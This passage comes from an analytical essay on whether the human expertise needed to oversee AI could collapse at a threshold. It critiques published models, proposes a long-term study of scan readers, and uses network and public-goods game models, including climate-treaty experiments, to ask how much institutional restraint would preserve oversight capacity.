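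A bigger problem is that the fitted equation has no threshold. It implies a single level of skill for any given level of delegation, and skill falls smoothly as delegation rises, as in Battu's model with γ = 1. The two stable outcomes appear only with the second equation, in which people delegate more as they lose skill. The test used data on internet use in place of that equation, so even a perfect fit would not have been evidence for or against a threshold.

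The scores also don't show anything that looks like a collapse. The OECD average fell from 500 to 472, or from 0.64 to 0.60 on the model's scale. The paper reports that this fall is smaller than its model predicts and treats that as a sign that tools like calculators are safe. It would presumably have counted a larger fall as support for the model too.

Internet use is also a strange measure of delegation. Taken literally, the fitted equation implies that a country with 95% of people online will eventually have an average mathematics score below 2. People can be online without delegating their mathematics work, and even AI use covers very different habits. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who used AI for tasks such as drafting or summarising scored around 20 points lower in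 science than those who did not, while weekly users of AI for general purposes did about as well as non-users. Weaker students may be more likely to have AI write their drafts, but we can't test this with a measure that treats all of these students alike.

The latest PISA scores came out after the model, so they can be used to test it. In the fitted equation, scores fall fastest when everybody is online, at 0.4% a year. This assumes that the equation's rates are yearly, as the size of the earlier decline implies. Starting from 472, scores would then fall by less than 6 points in three years. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports a fall of 9 points, to 463. The equation also allows a fall of at most 8 points between 2018 and 2022, but the actual fall was 15, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). The OECD average covers more countries than the model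 does, but the gap between the actual falls and the equation's limits is large.

These steeper falls don't support a threshold either. The pandemic disrupted schools in the earlier period, and the yearly decline slowed slightly in the later one. One comparison does fit the model. The OECD (2026) found that mathematics scores fell by 22 points in its member countries between 2015 and 2025, but by only 8 among other participants, many of which have fewer people online. However, the two groups also differ in many other ways.

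### Where the 0.85 comes from

In the two equations, a population with full skill and no delegation is stable until *K* reaches 1. The 0.85 figure is where the simulated average falls most steeply. Park, Kim and Han attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes some people into dependence early.

The threshold also depends on how much people delegate at the start. With the paper's standard settings and *K* at 0.85, the equations imply that fully skilled people who delegate 5% of their tasks will stop delegating, while those who delegate 15% will become dependent on AI. The simulation starts at 10%, with capability at 0.8.

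The paper calls the threshold robust because it stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 when the authors varied five settings one at a time. But for three of the five, the reported range doesn't include 0.85. The authors attribute this to using different standard values in those earlier runs. One of the five settings is the "scope" of AI, the share of work it can do, but neither published equation has a term for scope.

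Averages also hide what happened in individual runs. An average capability of 0.59 could mean that every run ended near 0.59, or that the runs formed two clusters, with about six in ten near full skill and the others near zero.

The model's equations produce two stable outcomes whatever the data show. The paper acknowledges this, calling the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis", but it overstates recovery time. It says that people who lost a skill completely and then gave up AI would need about 2,000 units of time to regain half of full capability. Solving the equation gives about 92. The 2,000 figure ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns, and another part of the paper gives a recovery time of 78 for the same value of ε. In this model, dependence lasts mainly because people keep delegating, so a society that stopped could recover far sooner than the paper suggests.

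### What the model predicts for today

Park, Kim and Han place AI systems on the scale by dividing each system's scores on four tests by those of human experts, with a maximum of 1. The tests cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. GPT-4's average would fall to 0.83 if one disputed bar exam result were revised. Exam scores may overstate how well AI does the job, but today's AI models would be close to the maximum on this measure. If the threshold model is right, collapse should therefore be under way.

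It is unclear how far along it should be, because a step of the simulation has no set length in weeks or years. In each step, people lose 3% of their skill at work they have delegated. The paper also estimates how fast people forget in several fields, and these rates suggest how long a step might be.

| Source of the forgetting rate | Fitted rate | Implied length of a step | Steps from March 2023 to December 2026 | Skill left after constant use of AI |
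|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 0.02 a week | 1.5 weeks | 130 | 2% |
| Navigation with GPS | 0.01 a month | 3 months | 15 | 64% |
| Airline flying | 0.002 a month | 15 months | 3 | 91% |

At the colonoscopy rate, doctors who had used AI constantly since GPT-4 came out would have almost no unaided skill left, and nobody has reported a loss that large. At the airline rate, the loss would be too small for most studies to detect. The model can fit almost any observation made so far, depending on which rate one chooses.

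None of these rates is reliable, because the authors fitted each one to a single observation. For example, they took the 21% fall in adenoma detection after three months of AI use and assumed that skill would keep declining at the same rate, which implies a loss of about 65% after a year. If the doctors had only become less attentive, the loss might have stopped at 21%. For the airline rate, they treated 38% of pilots failing a task as a 38% loss of skill in the average pilot. They based the GPS rate on a correlation between GPS use and memory loss, which can't by itself show how much memory people lost.

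### What ecologists found when they looked

Ecologists have argued about thresholds for decades, with much better data than exist for AI oversight. In *On using thresholds in addressing environmental change*, a researcher recalls that some 20 years ago, their group's experiments and field studies showed mostly gradual responses, while environmental policy relied on fixed thresholds.

Researchers pooled 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. Beyond a threshold, responses should also become more varied, as some ecosystems shift and others do not. Only three of the meta-analyses fitted this pattern, and none showed two clusters of outcomes.

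This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it seems, because when the group simulated ecosystems that did have thresholds, moderate random variation was enough to hide the clusters. Other ecologists replied that pooling data from different ecosystems makes this worse, since each may have its threshold in a different place. They pointed to experiments and observations that had found thresholds in various ecosystems, and argued that the risk of a threshold can justify caution even if nobody knows exactly where it is. The original group had argued that managers can't base limits on thresholds they can't detect, and that people who expect a threshold may neglect the harm done by small pressures. It had not denied that tipping points exist.

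Suppose expertise collapses suddenly in each of 50 professions, but at different levels of practice, ranging from 20% to 70%. Average expertise would decline smoothly as practice fell, and a researcher who pooled the data would wrongly conclude that there was no threshold. A regulator who assumed that 40% was safe for every profession would let many of them fail, because their thresholds are higher.

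Following one system closely works better. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a whole-lake experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. No study of AI and expertise yet combines a known pressure, a gradual increase in that pressure and a comparison case, as this experiment did.

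### A study that could settle it for one profession

No one should push a profession towards collapse as an experiment, but hospitals are already cutting back on unaided practice, and researchers could pay some of them to keep it. Scan reading would suit such a study because junior staff can record their own reading before they see the AI's, and the AI still checks every scan, so patients lose no protection.

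The study would need perhaps 60 regions in several countries, each of which trains most of its own readers. A lottery would assign 30 regions to receive funding immediately, for a quarter, half or all of their teaching hospitals. The other 30 would carry on as they liked for eight years and then get the same offer. Every region would face the same improvements in AI, so comparing regions within each year would separate the effect of practice from the effect of better AI.

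Each year, researchers would record how many scans juniors read unaided, how many teachers are active, what each trainee costs, how many training places hospitals fill, and how many readers arrive from elsewhere or leave. They would also test samples of juniors and experienced readers, working without AI, on a secret set of scans with known diagnoses. Ten years of past records would show each region's trend before the study began. The study would have to run for at least 20 years, so that the regions funded late had time to train new readers and researchers could see whether their stocks recovered.

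The most important result, an estimate of how strongly training depends on existing experts (γ), would come sooner and wouldn't require waiting for a collapse. With the same practice per reader, a region with half as many readers as another should produce about half as many newly competent juniors if γ is 1, but only about a quarter as many if γ is 2.

A region can have few readers for many reasons, some of which also harm training. Retirements allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can predict part of the fall in the number of readers from staff ages alone. A region that hired heavily in the 1990s will lose many readers around 2030, regardless of its hospitals' views on AI.

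Sixty regions would probably be enough. If such differences in stock are typically around 40%, and luck and local conditions typically move a region's training results by 30%, the estimate of γ would have a margin of error of about 0.2. With 15 regions, the margin would be about 0.4, which could be too large to distinguish a γ of 1 from a γ of 1.3.

| Measurement | Evidence for a threshold | Evidence for gradual decline |
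|---|---|---|
| Successors per expert, with equal practice | Falls as the stock shrinks, and drops below one while many experts remain | Stays the same or rises as the stock shrinks |
| Hospitals that keep teaching | Costs rise and places go unfilled as neighbours stop | Little change |
| Regions funded late | Some keep shrinking at a level of practice that sustains regions funded early | All move towards the level of regions funded early |
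| Recovery after a wave of retirements | Slows while the stock is still large | Slows only once the stock is small |

Researchers should publish these criteria before they collect the data, so that neither side can reinterpret a result it dislikes. They should give the most weight to the number of successors per expert, because that measure would also detect a threshold caused by course closures or discouraged students. The regions funded late would provide the most direct test of hysteresis, but only if some of them had lost a large share of their experts before the funding arrived.

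If γ were estimated at about 1.1, the margin of error would include 1, so we could not tell whether there is a threshold. That uncertainty would matter less in practice, because with returns so close to constant, most of the loss in Battu's model is gradual with or without a threshold.

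## From single professions to society as a whole

A long study of people who read scans could show whether their profession has a collapse threshold. Society also relies on accountants, engineers, lawyers and many others to oversee AI, and it may not have a threshold as a whole even if single professions do.

### Ten professions, ten thresholds

Suppose ten professions have critical shares of 10%, 15%, 20% and so on up to 55%, and the same share of institutions practises restraint in each. At 40% restraint, seven professions survive, and each further five points saves one more. A graph of surviving professions against restraint is therefore a staircase close to a straight line. With a hundred professions, the steps would hardly be visible. Restraint would then be close to a graded good for society, even though it was a threshold good in every profession.

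This works only if the critical shares differ. If all ten lay between 38% and 42%, a drop in restraint from 43% to 37% would end every profession. They probably do differ. In the extension of the Battu-based model to many institutions, the critical share ranged from 24% to 63% depending on γ alone. Translators and nuclear engineers also differ in how much of their work AI can do.

A count of surviving professions can still mislead, because some tasks need several professions at once. To check an AI system's case for approving a drug, a regulator might need a chemist, a doctor and a statistician. If their critical shares are 20%, 35% and 50%, the check requires 50% restraint, the highest of the three, because the chemist and the doctor can't find statistical errors. Society has many such tasks, so their thresholds would also be spread out, unless most of the tasks needed the same fragile profession.

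*Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) explains more generally when a system made of many parts changes gradually and when it changes suddenly. It describes networks in which each member can flip between two states, such as a bank becoming insolvent, and is more likely to flip if its neighbours have. If the members differ and have few links, each flips at its own level of stress, so the network changes gradually. If they are alike and closely linked, they keep each other from flipping until the stress is too great, then flip together.

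Help from neighbouring professions can hide the danger of collapse. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from repeated storms and seemed highly resilient until a sea urchin disease triggered a large-scale collapse in the 1980s. A profession that keeps borrowing teachers from its neighbours could look just as healthy while the supply of available teachers was shrinking.

### When one loss endangers others

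Professions depend on one another. Radiologists learn whether they were right about a tumour from pathologists, who examine the tissue. Accountants train under rules that regulators enforce, and universities spread the cost of laboratories and basic courses over many subjects. Losing one profession could therefore make training harder in others and raise their critical shares.

The table shows how many of the same ten professions survive if each one that fails raises the critical shares of the two ranked just below it.

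| Restraint | No dependence | Each loss adds 5 points | Each loss adds 10 points | Each loss adds 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 30% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the ten-point case, when restraint falls from 55% to 50%, the most fragile profession fails first. Its failure raises the next two critical shares from 50% to 60% and from 45% to 55%, so those professions also fail and cause two more to fail. The cascade stops at a profession whose critical share has risen from 30% to exactly 50%. After that, one profession fails for every further five-point fall in restraint. Moderate dependence therefore produces a partial collapse followed by a gradual decline.

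If each loss added less than the five-point gap between neighbouring critical shares, no two professions would fail together. When each loss adds 25 points, they all fail together, and society has a single critical share of 55%, that of its most fragile profession.

Dependence in this example runs one way, so it adds no hysteresis of its own, but mutual dependence would. Suppose two professions each need at least 30% restraint while the other exists and at least 50% once the other is gone. Both survive until restraint drops below 30%, then both fail, and neither can restart until restraint reaches 50%.

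### What network models add

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) worked out how failures cascade between two large networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node has one partner in the other network, and works only if that partner works and the node is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

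If nodes have an average of four random links, the main cluster of a single network shrinks smoothly and disappears once 75% of the nodes are lost. The interdependent pair fails after losing only 39%, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to zero. A few very well-connected nodes make a single network sturdier but make the pair more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A large radiology department could similarly depend on a handful of medical physicists.

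The amount of dependence needed for the abrupt collapse varies with the networks' layout. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks, A and B, in which not every node has to depend on the other network. In one case, all of B's nodes depend on A. If fewer than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B, then B shrinks gradually to nothing as A loses nodes, and above 21% it collapses abruptly. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) finds that in grids whose nodes link only to their nearest neighbours, any dependence at all makes the collapse abrupt.

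These results are less clear-cut when numbers are small. Buldyrev and colleagues note that some finite networks close to the critical point fall apart while others of the same size do not. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) finds that chance makes sharp transitions more gradual in a model of people who join a movement once enough others have. A society with a few dozen professions might therefore have a range over which joint collapse becomes increasingly likely, rather than an exact critical share.

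Strong mutual dependence probably makes a system of professions, like a network of nodes, less able to tolerate losses, and may turn a gradual decline into an abrupt one. The numbers don't carry over, though, because a node that loses its only partner fails at once and for good, whereas a profession can hire examiners from abroad or take over a lost neighbour's courses. If 40% of professions failed at random, a profession with one possible supplier of examiners would have a 40% chance of losing it, but one with three would have only a 6.4% chance of losing them all. Professions also don't need to belong to a "main cluster" of other professions.

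Splitting universities into separate training schools could do more harm than good. Scheffer and colleagues report that networks whose members help each other, like plants and pollinators, tend to be sturdier when specialists attach to well-connected generalists, and universities play the generalist's role for many professions. However, they also report a case for keeping professions apart from finance, where Haldane and May recommended more variety and separation between banks to reduce the risk of a general crisis.

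### The same AI in every profession

Professions could also fail together without depending on one another. Suppose one AI system becomes good enough at everything that restraint in all ten professions falls from 60% to 5% within five years, taking every profession past its critical share. The professions would still cross their thresholds one after another, but too quickly for society to learn from the first failures, because expertise stocks take decades to shrink. If AI mastered programming ten years before surgery, surgeons would have some warning.

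If professions share an AI system, a flaw in it could also affect all of them at once. They would then all need their experts most at the same time, so none could spare any to help the others.

There are some signs of a common cause. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) review research on journalism, office work, education, healthcare and defence, and list the erosion of people's abilities among six risks that recur across these fields. They also describe cascades from one kind of risk to another. For example, detailed explanations meant to make AI more transparent can overload doctors and lead them to rely on it more. These cascades are not evidence that the loss of skill in one profession causes a loss in another.

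### AI that helps people check AI

If AI does much of the checking, society may need far fewer experts. Suppose a country's hospitals produce 100,000 scans a day and one person can read 50. Reading them all without AI takes 2,000 people. If one AI system writes the reports and a second picks out the 5% most likely to be wrong, 100 people can review those.

But a profession may need more experts to renew itself than hospitals need to employ. If the minimum viable stock is 300 and hospitals employ only the 100 they need, the profession will keep shrinking until it has fewer than 100. A checking tool that reduces the number of experts hospitals need could therefore cause the collapse it was supposed to make harmless, unless it also made training easier.

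The checking tool may also miss more errors than it seems to. If the first AI is wrong in 10 reports out of 1,000 and the tool catches 90% of errors, one error gets through. But if the two systems learned from similar data, and the tool therefore misses half of the errors and catches 90% of the rest, 5.5 get through. The systems would agree on most of the wrong reports, and a hospital that counted disagreements might think the reports had improved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this a "false confidence trap". Its model assumes a large penalty for shared blind spots, but the paper doesn't measure how large the penalty is.

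Somebody therefore has to judge the checking tool, which is difficult when AI outperforms the judges. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65% right, and the leading AI model scored about 94% by 2026, according to the World Economic Forum article. Planted errors help because whoever plants an error already knows the right answer and doesn't have to outperform the AI. But they have to know the field well enough to invent mistakes like those both systems would miss.

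Relying on a few judges can create a threshold of its own. Suppose a checking tool also teaches its users, and so halves the critical share in all ten professions, to between 5% and 27.5%. Suppose also that nobody can safely use the tool without the specialists who test it, and that these specialists are a profession with a critical share of 30%. At 30% restraint, all ten professions survive, compared with five without the tool. Just below 30%, the specialists disappear, the old critical shares return and only four professions survive. The tool is well worth having, but with it six professions collapse at once, whereas without it they would collapse one by one as restraint fell.

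### How few people would be enough?

Oversight capacity includes checking AI, correcting it and replacing it, and these need very different numbers of people. One person could estimate the scan-reading AI's error rate by reading a random sample of 1,000 scans in 20 working days. Three people reading the same sample independently would produce a more reliable estimate. In the example, correcting the doubtful reports takes 100 people, and replacing the AI takes 2,000.

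Some oversight functions matter more than others because nothing else would reveal the errors they catch. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models the cost of checking a task as proportional to the time before its results are known, divided by the stock of human experience. An institution checks the task only if this cost is within its budget. If the stock halves, the longest delay at which the institution can still check a task also halves, say from ten years to five. So as experience declines, society again loses oversight in steps, starting with the tasks whose results take longest to appear.

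A mistake in a delivery route shows up the same day, and software can check a formal proof. But harm from a drug can appear late. As the paper notes, chemists could make thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, before biologists could verify its long-term effects. The experts hardest to do without are probably those who can recognise such harm in advance and those who test the tools used for checking. Hospitals and power grids also need enough people on duty to keep running when AI fails.

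A country might maintain a small group of experts for the essential functions. A group of twenty, with 2.5% retiring each year, needs only one successor every two years. That is too few to sustain a university course, but a government could pay for apprenticeships, much as the US keeps its weapons designers in practice. Such a group would be easy to lose, since a single company could hire half of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the best experts will gather in a few firms that can afford to insure the work of AI, leaving other customers with "best-effort automation". Experts would then be available mainly where failures are expensive for the firm, even if failures elsewhere harm many people who each lose a little.

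### Has anyone modelled society as a whole?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* comes closest. In its core model, the economy's stock of experience, *S*, changes at a rate of

*W* + *P* − *dS*

where *W* is the time people spend on routine work, *P* is the time they spend on simulated practice and *d* is the rate at which experience is lost. The stock always settles at (*W* + *P*)/*d*. If *W* is 0.4, *P* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.05, it settles at 10. If AI takes over half of the routine work, it settles at 6, and if AI takes over all of it, at 2. There is no threshold, and more practice restores the stock, because learning in this equation doesn't depend on how many experts there are. The paper also describes two possible futures, a "hollow" economy and an "augmented" one, and a tipping point between useful and harmful AI. That tipping point is a level of AI alignment, not of human expertise, and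 the paper only sketches this part of the theory.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, present a model that links human thinking, data quality and the capability of AI trained on that data. They claim that the healthy state becomes unstable once reliance on AI passes a critical level. With their simulation settings, however, the equations have only one steady state for each level of reliance, and it is always stable. The threshold they mark is the point where data quality falls most steeply, so the simulation shows a steep decline but no collapse threshold. They describe the model as conceptual and not quantitatively validated.

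The other candidates concern different questions. The 0.85 in *The enrichment paradox* is a level of AI capability, not a share of institutions, and the danger in Ide's economy-wide model is slower skill growth, not a collapse.

None of these models estimates what share of institutions would have to practise restraint for a society to keep its oversight capacity, and there appears to be no published estimate. Even a rough one would require knowing the critical shares for many professions and how strongly each profession depends on the others, and nobody seems to have measured either.

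## How much restraint is enough

Even if researchers measured a profession's critical share, its institutions would still have to choose to meet it, and each would rather leave the restraint to others. Whether restraint is worthwhile for an institution depends on how much difference that institution can make by itself.

### A game with 20 institutions

This example has 20 equal institutions and uses the settings that gave a critical share of 42% in the extension of Battu's model, so at least nine must restrain. An institution that restrains loses *c* a year. The stock runs from 0 to 1, and every institution values it at *b* per unit, whether or not it restrains. The table compares one shared stock with separate stocks, where the benefit grows with each institution that restrains.

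| Institutions restraining | Shared stock | Added by the last one | Separate stocks, total | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

When exactly nine institutions sharing a stock restrain themselves, the stock would eventually fall to zero if any one of them stopped, so each does better by continuing as long as *c* is below about 0.64*b*. A tenth would add only 0.07 to the stock, so the number stays at nine unless *c* is very small. Nobody restraining is also stable, because an institution that restrained itself alone would bear *c* and the stock would still collapse.

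With separate stocks, an institution benefits from restraint only if *c* is below about 0.05*b*, however many others restrain. But each institution that restrains is worth 0.95*b* to the 20 together. If *c* is 0.2*b*, they face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by not restraining, whatever the others do, even though all would be much better off if they all restrained. This calculation counts only the national total. A hospital with its own scan readers can also call on them when its AI fails, so it may be willing to restrain at a higher *c*.

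A shared stock without increasing returns is an intermediate case. The first institution to show restraint adds 0.11 to the stock, the fifth adds 0.05 and the ninth adds 0.03. If *c* is 0.05*b*, five institutions show restraint and the stock settles at about 0.63, although the group would do best if all 20 did. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* analyses this kind of game, in which each participant adds something, but less than the one before.

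The threshold version closely resembles a game in Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984), where people get a good only if enough of them make a fixed contribution. They showed that it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number to contribute, meaning that nobody would gain by changing their choice alone. But the theory doesn't determine who contributes. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine institutions out of 20, and each institution would prefer to be among the eleven that don't contribute.

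If institutions haven't agreed on which of them will restrain, whether any one of them is decisive depends on chance. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study the case where everyone contributes with the same probability. Under their formula, each of the 20 institutions has at most an 18% chance of being decisive, which cuts the expected value of being decisive from 0.64*b* to at most 0.12*b*. With 200 institutions and the same critical share, the chance is at most 6%. A large profession therefore needs some way to assign restraint, such as a professional body that decides which hospitals teach.

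Fewer and larger owners would make this easier. If one company ran nine of the 20 hospitals, it could meet the threshold alone, and it would gain from restraint at any cost below 0.64*b* per hospital. A national health service that ran all 20 could not leave the cost to anyone else.

The figures also compare long-run outcomes without accounting for the delay before the benefit arrives. An institution that discounts the future at 3% a year values a benefit 30 years away at about 41% of its size, so 0.64*b* shrinks to 0.26*b*. Managers who expect to leave within five years may ignore the benefit entirely.

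Battu reaches a similar conclusion without modeling a game, by assuming that users care less about future capacity than society does. In the paper's illustration, users give future capacity a weight of 0.035, while society gives it 0.58. With those numbers, society does best at about 47% of full AI use, below the tipping point of 58%, while users do best with full use. The weights are invented, so the example shows only how a gap in priorities can lead to a collapse that society would have avoided.

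### When nobody knows the threshold

Now suppose the critical number is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15, and that the stock is worth 0.64*b* to each institution once enough of them restrain. An institution that joins four to fourteen others has a 1 in 11 chance of being decisive, so its expected gain is about 0.06*b*, hardly more than the 0.05*b* it would gain with separate stocks. Unless they give up very little by restraining, the institutions again face a prisoner's dilemma, even though the threshold is real.

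An institution deciding for itself therefore has little reason to care whether a threshold exists, because its gain is about the same either way. A regulator has good reason to care, because restraint by eight institutions would preserve 0.38 of capacity in one case and possibly none in the other.

Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, argued that a treaty can easily coordinate countries if they know where the threshold is and the benefit of not crossing it far exceeds the cost. Uncertainty about the threshold's location typically makes coordination collapse, but uncertainty about the damage does not. According to *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, even a tiny uncertainty about the total required can leave a public good underprovided.

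Barrett and Dannenberg (2012, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*) tested the argument on 400 students in Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but the pledges were not binding.

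Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought an average of 77 chips. Nine of those ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of suffering it. By contrast, all ten groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

The theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. An expensive chip pays back €0.05, so it costs its buyer a net €0.95. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *W* chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W*. The chip is worth buying only if *W* is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five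 versions of the game with 100 students in each.

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as much as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as predicted. At 10, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance, but at 20 every group failed.

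The same rule applies to the 20 institutions. If an institution gives up 0.2*b* by showing restraint, restraint is worthwhile only when there are at most three possible critical numbers, because 0.64*b* divided by three is 0.21*b* and divided by four is 0.16*b*. A study of 60 regions like the one described earlier might just narrow the possibilities to three. It would estimate the strength of increasing returns, γ, to within about 0.2. If γ is 2 and researchers knew every other setting exactly, the critical number would have to be 8, 9 or 10. They wouldn't know the other settings exactly, so institutions would probably need more than good research to cooperate.

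Even a vague threshold encourages more effort than none. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg report that groups bought 49 chips when there was no threshold and 77 when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Warning institutions about a possible collapse could therefore increase restraint, though not necessarily by enough to prevent one. The three papers report the same results for the known threshold and for the widest range, so those results appear to come from the same games and not to be independent confirmation.

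These students decided only once, while hospitals can watch each other for years. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups knew they had to contribute $120 together to reach the threshold. The others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and some of them learned halfway through that the range was narrower.

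| What groups knew | Average contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrowest warning clearly raised contributions. The rise from 30% to 70% of groups needs confirmation, because it wasn't statistically significant with only ten groups in each version. It is also worrying that only two of the ten groups given this warning paid the $132, or $22 per member, that would have made them safe.

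In every version with a threshold, the players knew that it existed, that they were all equal, and at least roughly how much they would lose by missing it. Institutions facing a loss of expertise know none of this. On the other hand, the experiments had no regulator who could fine players for breaking their pledges.

### Is delegation a prisoner's dilemma?

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) assumes that checking AI output is a prisoner's dilemma. In its basic game, two people each choose whether to check the output or accept it to save time. Each does best by accepting it while the other checks, next best if both check, worse if neither does, and worst by being the only one who checks. Accepting is therefore the better choice whatever the other person does. Hila expects this to lead to "delegation lock-in", in which careful users give up checking because it puts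 them at a disadvantage.

The paper assumes this order of payoffs and doesn't measure it. That order also rules out any case where one person's checking is decisive. In the 20-institution game with a known threshold and a cost of 0.2*b*, an institution that expects eight others to restrain does better by restraining too. Hila's game describes the same institutions well if they have separate stocks or don't know where the threshold is. It is also mainly about whether people check today's output, which better incentives could change quickly, whereas the 20 institutions are deciding whether people will be able to check in 30 years.

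Hila doesn't think lock-in is inevitable. A minority who care about accuracy or understanding might keep checking, and organisations could change the payoffs with audits, disclosure rules and penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a successful example from environmental policy. It restricts trade with countries that stay out, so countries benefit from joining once enough others have joined.

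A profession could do something similar with a levy. If nine of 20 hospitals teach, charging all 20 a fee of 0.45*c* would cover the whole cost of teaching, and no hospital would be better off by not teaching. Palfrey and Rosenthal also considered refunds for people who contribute when too few others do. Hospitals can't get back 20 years of teaching costs, but they could sign an agreement that takes effect only once enough of them have signed. Signing would then carry little risk, because no hospital would have to restrain alone.

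### When partial restraint lasts and when it only buys time

Knowing whether a threshold exists is not enough to tell whether partial restraint will work. With a threshold, partial restraint can be sufficient or useless, depending on which side of the threshold the total falls. Without one, it can preserve part of the capacity permanently or only delay the loss. The table shows the long-run stock of capacity under four sets of assumptions.

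| Assumptions | 4 of 20 restrain | 9 of 20 restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stock, increasing returns | 0 | 0.64 |
| Shared stock, no increasing returns, AI users keep some practice | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Shared stock, no increasing returns, AI users stop practising | 0 | 0.60 |
| Separate stocks | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The third row shows that restraint can fail even without increasing returns. Four practising institutions slow the decline but can't stop it, because they train too few people to replace everyone who loses the skill. If five more joined them before the last experts had gone, the stock would recover to 0.60. With increasing returns, however, nine institutions can't restore a stock that has already fallen below 0.36.

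Separate stocks of skill preserve a lasting share only if each institution can renew its own. A hospital too small to run a course or attract a teacher would still lose its skill, but later than the others. So would a hospital that did teach, if those that didn't kept hiring away its readers.

Improvements in AI can also mean that restraint only delays a loss of knowledge it would otherwise have prevented. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people who receive AI advice learn less as it becomes more accurate, so if everyone consults AI somewhat less, society only postpones the loss. If some people do without the advice altogether and effort is not too sensitive to rewards, they preserve a lasting stock of knowledge however accurate AI becomes. The most durable form of restraint is therefore to reserve some work for people to do without AI.

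Restraint can still be worthwhile even if it only delays the collapse. In the model with a threshold, the collapse takes about seven times as long when eight institutions restrain themselves as when none do. Society could use that time to measure how training responds to a shrinking stock, or to persuade a ninth institution to join them.

### Setting a safety margin

Suppose a regulator believes that the critical number lies between 5 and 15, with every number equally likely. Each further institution that shows restraint then adds a 1 in 11 chance of saving a stock worth 0.64*b* to each of the 20 institutions, or about 1.2*b* in total. If an institution gives up less than that by showing restraint, the regulator should require restraint from 15 institutions rather than a number near the middle of the range, such as nine, which would leave a 55% chance of collapse.

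The answer is less extreme if the regulator thinks that critical numbers near 10 are more likely. Suppose a critical number of 5 has a probability of 1 in 36, and the probability rises in even steps to 6 in 36 for 10, then falls back to 1 in 36 for 15. At a cost of 0.5*b*, a fourteenth institution is worth requiring, but a fifteenth would lower the risk of collapse by only 1 in 36, so the regulator would stop at fourteen and accept a risk of about 3%.

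A margin is useful even if the critical number is known to be nine, partly because some institutions will break their promises. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, a rule that binds exactly nine succeeds only 39% of the time, while one that binds 12 succeeds 97% of the time. Only two of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups missed a known threshold, each because one member bought far less than promised.

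AI will also keep improving. Nine institutions would no longer be enough if AI users' practice fell from 0.25 to 0.21, but twelve would be enough even if AI users stopped practising altogether. A larger stock of experts also survives larger shocks. If a wave of retirements removed half of the experts, a profession with nine restraining institutions would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, below its minimum viable stock of 0.36. A profession with twelve would fall from 0.80 to 0.40 and recover, because its minimum is only 0.20.

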